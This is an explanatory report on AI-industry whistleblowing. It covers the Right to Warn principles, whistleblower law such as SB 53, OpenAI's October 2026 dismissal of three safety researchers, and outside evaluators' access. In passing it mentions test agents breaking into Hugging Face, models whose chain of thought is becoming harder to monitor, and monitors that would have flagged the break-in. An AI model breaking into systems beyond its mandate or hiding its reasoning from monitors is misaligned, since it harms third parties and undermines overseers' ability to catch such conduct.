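In 2025, the Wall Street Journal published a second account, Keach Hagey's reconstruction of Sam Altman's dismissal. She reports that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missed approval when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. The lapse therefore concerns governance as well as testing, because the people responsible for oversight heard about it by accident.

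Kokotajlo's claim named a company, a country, a year and a body whose approval should have left a record. It also involved a second company, Microsoft, which had its own records and a reputation to protect, and could not easily keep giving an answer that its own engineers knew to be wrong.

Kokotajlo's correct claim should raise an outsider's trust in his other claims a little. Suppose a well-informed former employee is right about such things 90% of the time and a poorly informed one 50% of the time. If Kokotajlo initially seemed equally likely to be either, one correct claim raises the chance that he is well informed to about 64%. That makes his figure of 16 remaining AGI safety staff more credible, but it is still one person's estimate, made after he had left.

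### What became of the four principles

Two years after *Right to Warn*, companies and lawmakers have adopted parts of the first two of its four principles and almost none of the last.

| Principle | OpenAI | California's SB 53, in force | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreements against criticism | Dropped its non-disparagement clauses | Bans contracts that block protected reports | Bars forced arbitration of retaliation claims |
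| Anonymous process | Hotline since March 2024 | Required inside large developers | Not required |
| Open criticism in public | Says it encourages debate | Not covered | Not covered |
| No retaliation for going public as a last resort | No commitment | Not covered | Not covered |

OpenAI has also published its whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it graded to have published its full policy. It also found that OpenAI did so only after the press exposed its terms for departing employees.

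The whistleblower rules in California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to their directors every quarter. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of the reports the office receives. The summary would give outsiders a rough version of the count that Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for in 2024.

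The act's weak point is its threshold, which requires an employee to reasonably believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues, who want a broader federal law, put that threshold at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If an OpenAI employee had warned the state in June 2026 that test agents might break into another company, the warning would probably not have met the threshold, although the break-in at Hugging Face a month later alarmed the industry.

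Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill, introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger fell short of catastrophe. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill would cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and give them six years to bring a claim. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending in November. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators stopped two AI safety bills in September, and Grassley's was probably one of them. He and Senator Chris Coons have also offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always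 passes.

Federal law could also weaken California's rules. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable models, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau and colleagues reports that Trahan, the bill's co-author, has since been reworking it to override only state laws less strict than the bill. It isn't clear how either version would affect SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

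The nearest legal equivalent to the fourth principle is the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who go public after official channels have failed to act. But it covers only breaches of law, so it would not help someone worried about a risk that no law forbids.

### The letter of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. A week later they published a four-page letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. The letter is the only main collective statement in which named people describe specific recent events inside a company and their own part in them.

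Much of the dispute is about monitorability. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and a model is monitorable to the extent that researchers can tell what it is doing by reading them. On 1 September The Information, a news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused" but also warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

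Korbak and colleagues make these claims about their dismissals:

- None of them leaked the information in that article, and they do not know who did. They say that it damaged their own work on getting companies to limit such designs.
- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and tried to follow OpenAI's changing policies.
- Balesni discussed limits on unmonitorable models with outsiders as part of his job. Directors and senior executives knew of this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
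- Wang's phone mixed an executive's emails with her own, so she could not tell which inbox a message had come to.
- A rumour that they had shared a board-level memo rests on a mistaken assumption, and OpenAI never asked them about it.

They end with three recommendations for OpenAI. It should give outside assessors the continuing, employee-like access that Altman promised on 12 September. As long as it relies on monitoring for safety, it should not pursue designs that make models harder to monitor. It should also set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, so that the limits are clear.

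### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October. In the full text, which Financial Express published, they say an internal investigation found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They deny that the dismissals were about safety concerns, and say the company forgives mistakes made in good faith and does not want a public exchange about individual cases.

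The company gave other outlets slightly more detail. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) reported that it told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. These explanations are consistent, since all concern the handling of information, but none includes a date, a document or a recipient.

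The researchers say they were told little more in private. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang says the reason was the executive's email.

### The evidence on each side

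Later in October the Wall Street Journal published a fuller account, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It links the dismissals to the search for the source of The Information's story. OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, was the leaker, and asked to see their Signal messages with him. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour.

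Several facts support OpenAI. The researchers had an unusual amount of contact with the person it suspected. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal against opaque designs, and Balesni had circulated it to about two dozen colleagues and written a similar one. METR had also hired Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had not approved Signal for this work. A company looking for a leak about model design would reasonably start with people who were campaigning on that subject and discussing it with an outsider through disappearing messages.

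Some evidence also supports the researchers. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he shared only a version of his proposal without company secrets. Korbak had an official reason to talk to METR's team, and he calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. OpenAI's spokeswoman said Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the mailbox itself. That is hard to reconcile with the reason Wang says she was given, unless OpenAI objected to something Wang did with the emails.

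Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, was too quick to conclude that the reasons were probably a pretext because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the meetings were simultaneous. A single investigation can find different violations by different people, and a company worried about leaks would dismiss them all at once so that nobody could warn the others. The missing written reasons are slightly better grounds for suspicion. If a company with a good reason would withhold the details 80% of the time, and one with a pretext 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.19, and withholding them raises an even chance of a pretext to 54%.

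Balesni first blamed OpenAI's near-term interests but later became less certain about the motive. After the Journal's report, he said part of him wished it had been only a "badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. An honest mistake by exhausted investigators, which would mean both sides were sincere, fits the public evidence about as well as retaliation does.

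Earlier dismissals led to similar disputes. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said a memo he had sent the board about weak security was a major reason for his dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. One proven case of retaliation would refute OpenAI's general denial, but no court or regulator has publicly ruled on any of these dismissals.

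### What outsiders can check, and what stays sealed

The October letter is specific enough to show an outsider who could settle each question.

| Question | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Korbak break the rules in talking to METR? | He followed rules that were still changing | He used an unapproved channel, among other violations | OpenAI, from its policies and internal messages |
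| Did Balesni share design secrets? | He had permission and removed sensitive details | No details | Greenblatt, and the director and executive he consulted |
| Did Wang misuse the mailbox? | She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem | OpenAI, from its email logs and IT requests |
| Who leaked the Astra story? | Not them | No public finding | The Information's reporters, who will protect the source |

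Because the signatories gave their names and described what they did, journalists could ask Greenblatt, METR and OpenAI about particular events. The reporting produced the story of the phones and the Signal messages, which neither the letter nor OpenAI's reply had mentioned. It also turned up a small inconsistency, since the letter refers to discussions with "board members", but Balesni told the Journal about one board member and one senior executive. This may be only loose wording, but readers could not have noticed it if the letter had been anonymous and about general concerns.

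OpenAI will not release its investigation file, which would probably describe the model designs it wants to protect, and the researchers cannot produce messages that have disappeared, even if those messages would clear them. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. A lawsuit might force OpenAI to disclose the file, since SB 53 puts a heavy burden of proof on the employer once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal. But the law protects reports to managers and government, not conversations with a nonprofit evaluator. Two years earlier, *Right to Warn* had asked for a protected route to an independent organisation, which the researchers still lacked.

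Members of Congress have started asking for the sealed material. On 29 October twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, with answers due on 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Democrats also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not have to answer, but Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and from January their committee chairs will be able to subpoena the records.

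### What happened to outside access

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside assessors much less access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research (which Balesni had helped to found). It did not end its work with METR, so the first of these fears was wrong.

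The second half is harder to judge. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but concluded they fell well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The agreements are short pilots, the assessors cannot use OpenAI's internal messaging system, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI vouches for it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to vouch. All three researchers called the terms a retreat.

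But the retreat, if it was one, seems to have begun before the dismissals. Balesni recalls that in the week he left, outside auditors were already negotiating over small improvements in access, and that he asked colleagues why, given what Altman had promised. His own account therefore suggests that the dismissals did not cause the narrower terms. Anthropic also withheld its model architectures, even though it agreed to give METR's staff employee-like access, including office space and internal tools.

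### Which claims proved testable

Claims could be tested when someone other than the accused company held the evidence. Vox could publish OpenAI's exit papers because former employees had copies. Microsoft could confirm Kokotajlo's claim about India because it knew what it had run there. The researchers could rely on Pachocki's description of the monitorability of frontier models as "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction" without revealing anything confidential. By contrast, the company holds almost all the evidence about motives, staffing and computing power, and claims on those subjects have remained disputed or untested. Specific wording helped, but it wasn't enough. Kokotajlo's staffing figure is as precise as his claim about India, but no other company could confirm the figure.

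No collective statement has produced a verified fact about safety resources. The closest attempt concerns OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work on controlling AI much more capable than people. A year later, five senators asked what percentage the company was devoting to safety research, a question quoted in Cointelegraph's *US lawmakers send a letter to OpenAI requesting government access*. Altman replied publicly that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, but he did not say how much it had used. The new wording also made the promise easier to keep, because work by any team that OpenAI described as safety could now count.

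Most of what outsiders have learned about testing came from journalists and their sources. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May release date. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but said the launch had been stressful for its teams (quoted in Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). *Not for Private Gain* repeats the claim that testing was rushed but adds no new evidence for it.

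In 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI has since said that its new monitors, run on the records of the incident, flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. That supports the employees' warning, although it is easier to design a monitor that catches an attack once the attack has happened.

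The most specific recent figure about resources also came from the press, and it concerns security, not safety research. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites one unnamed person who said that in August 2026 an executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. OpenAI's spokeswoman said only that the company invested heavily in security. Five people familiar with its practices described years of internal warnings about security, some made before ChatGPT existed. None of the main collective statements included that history.
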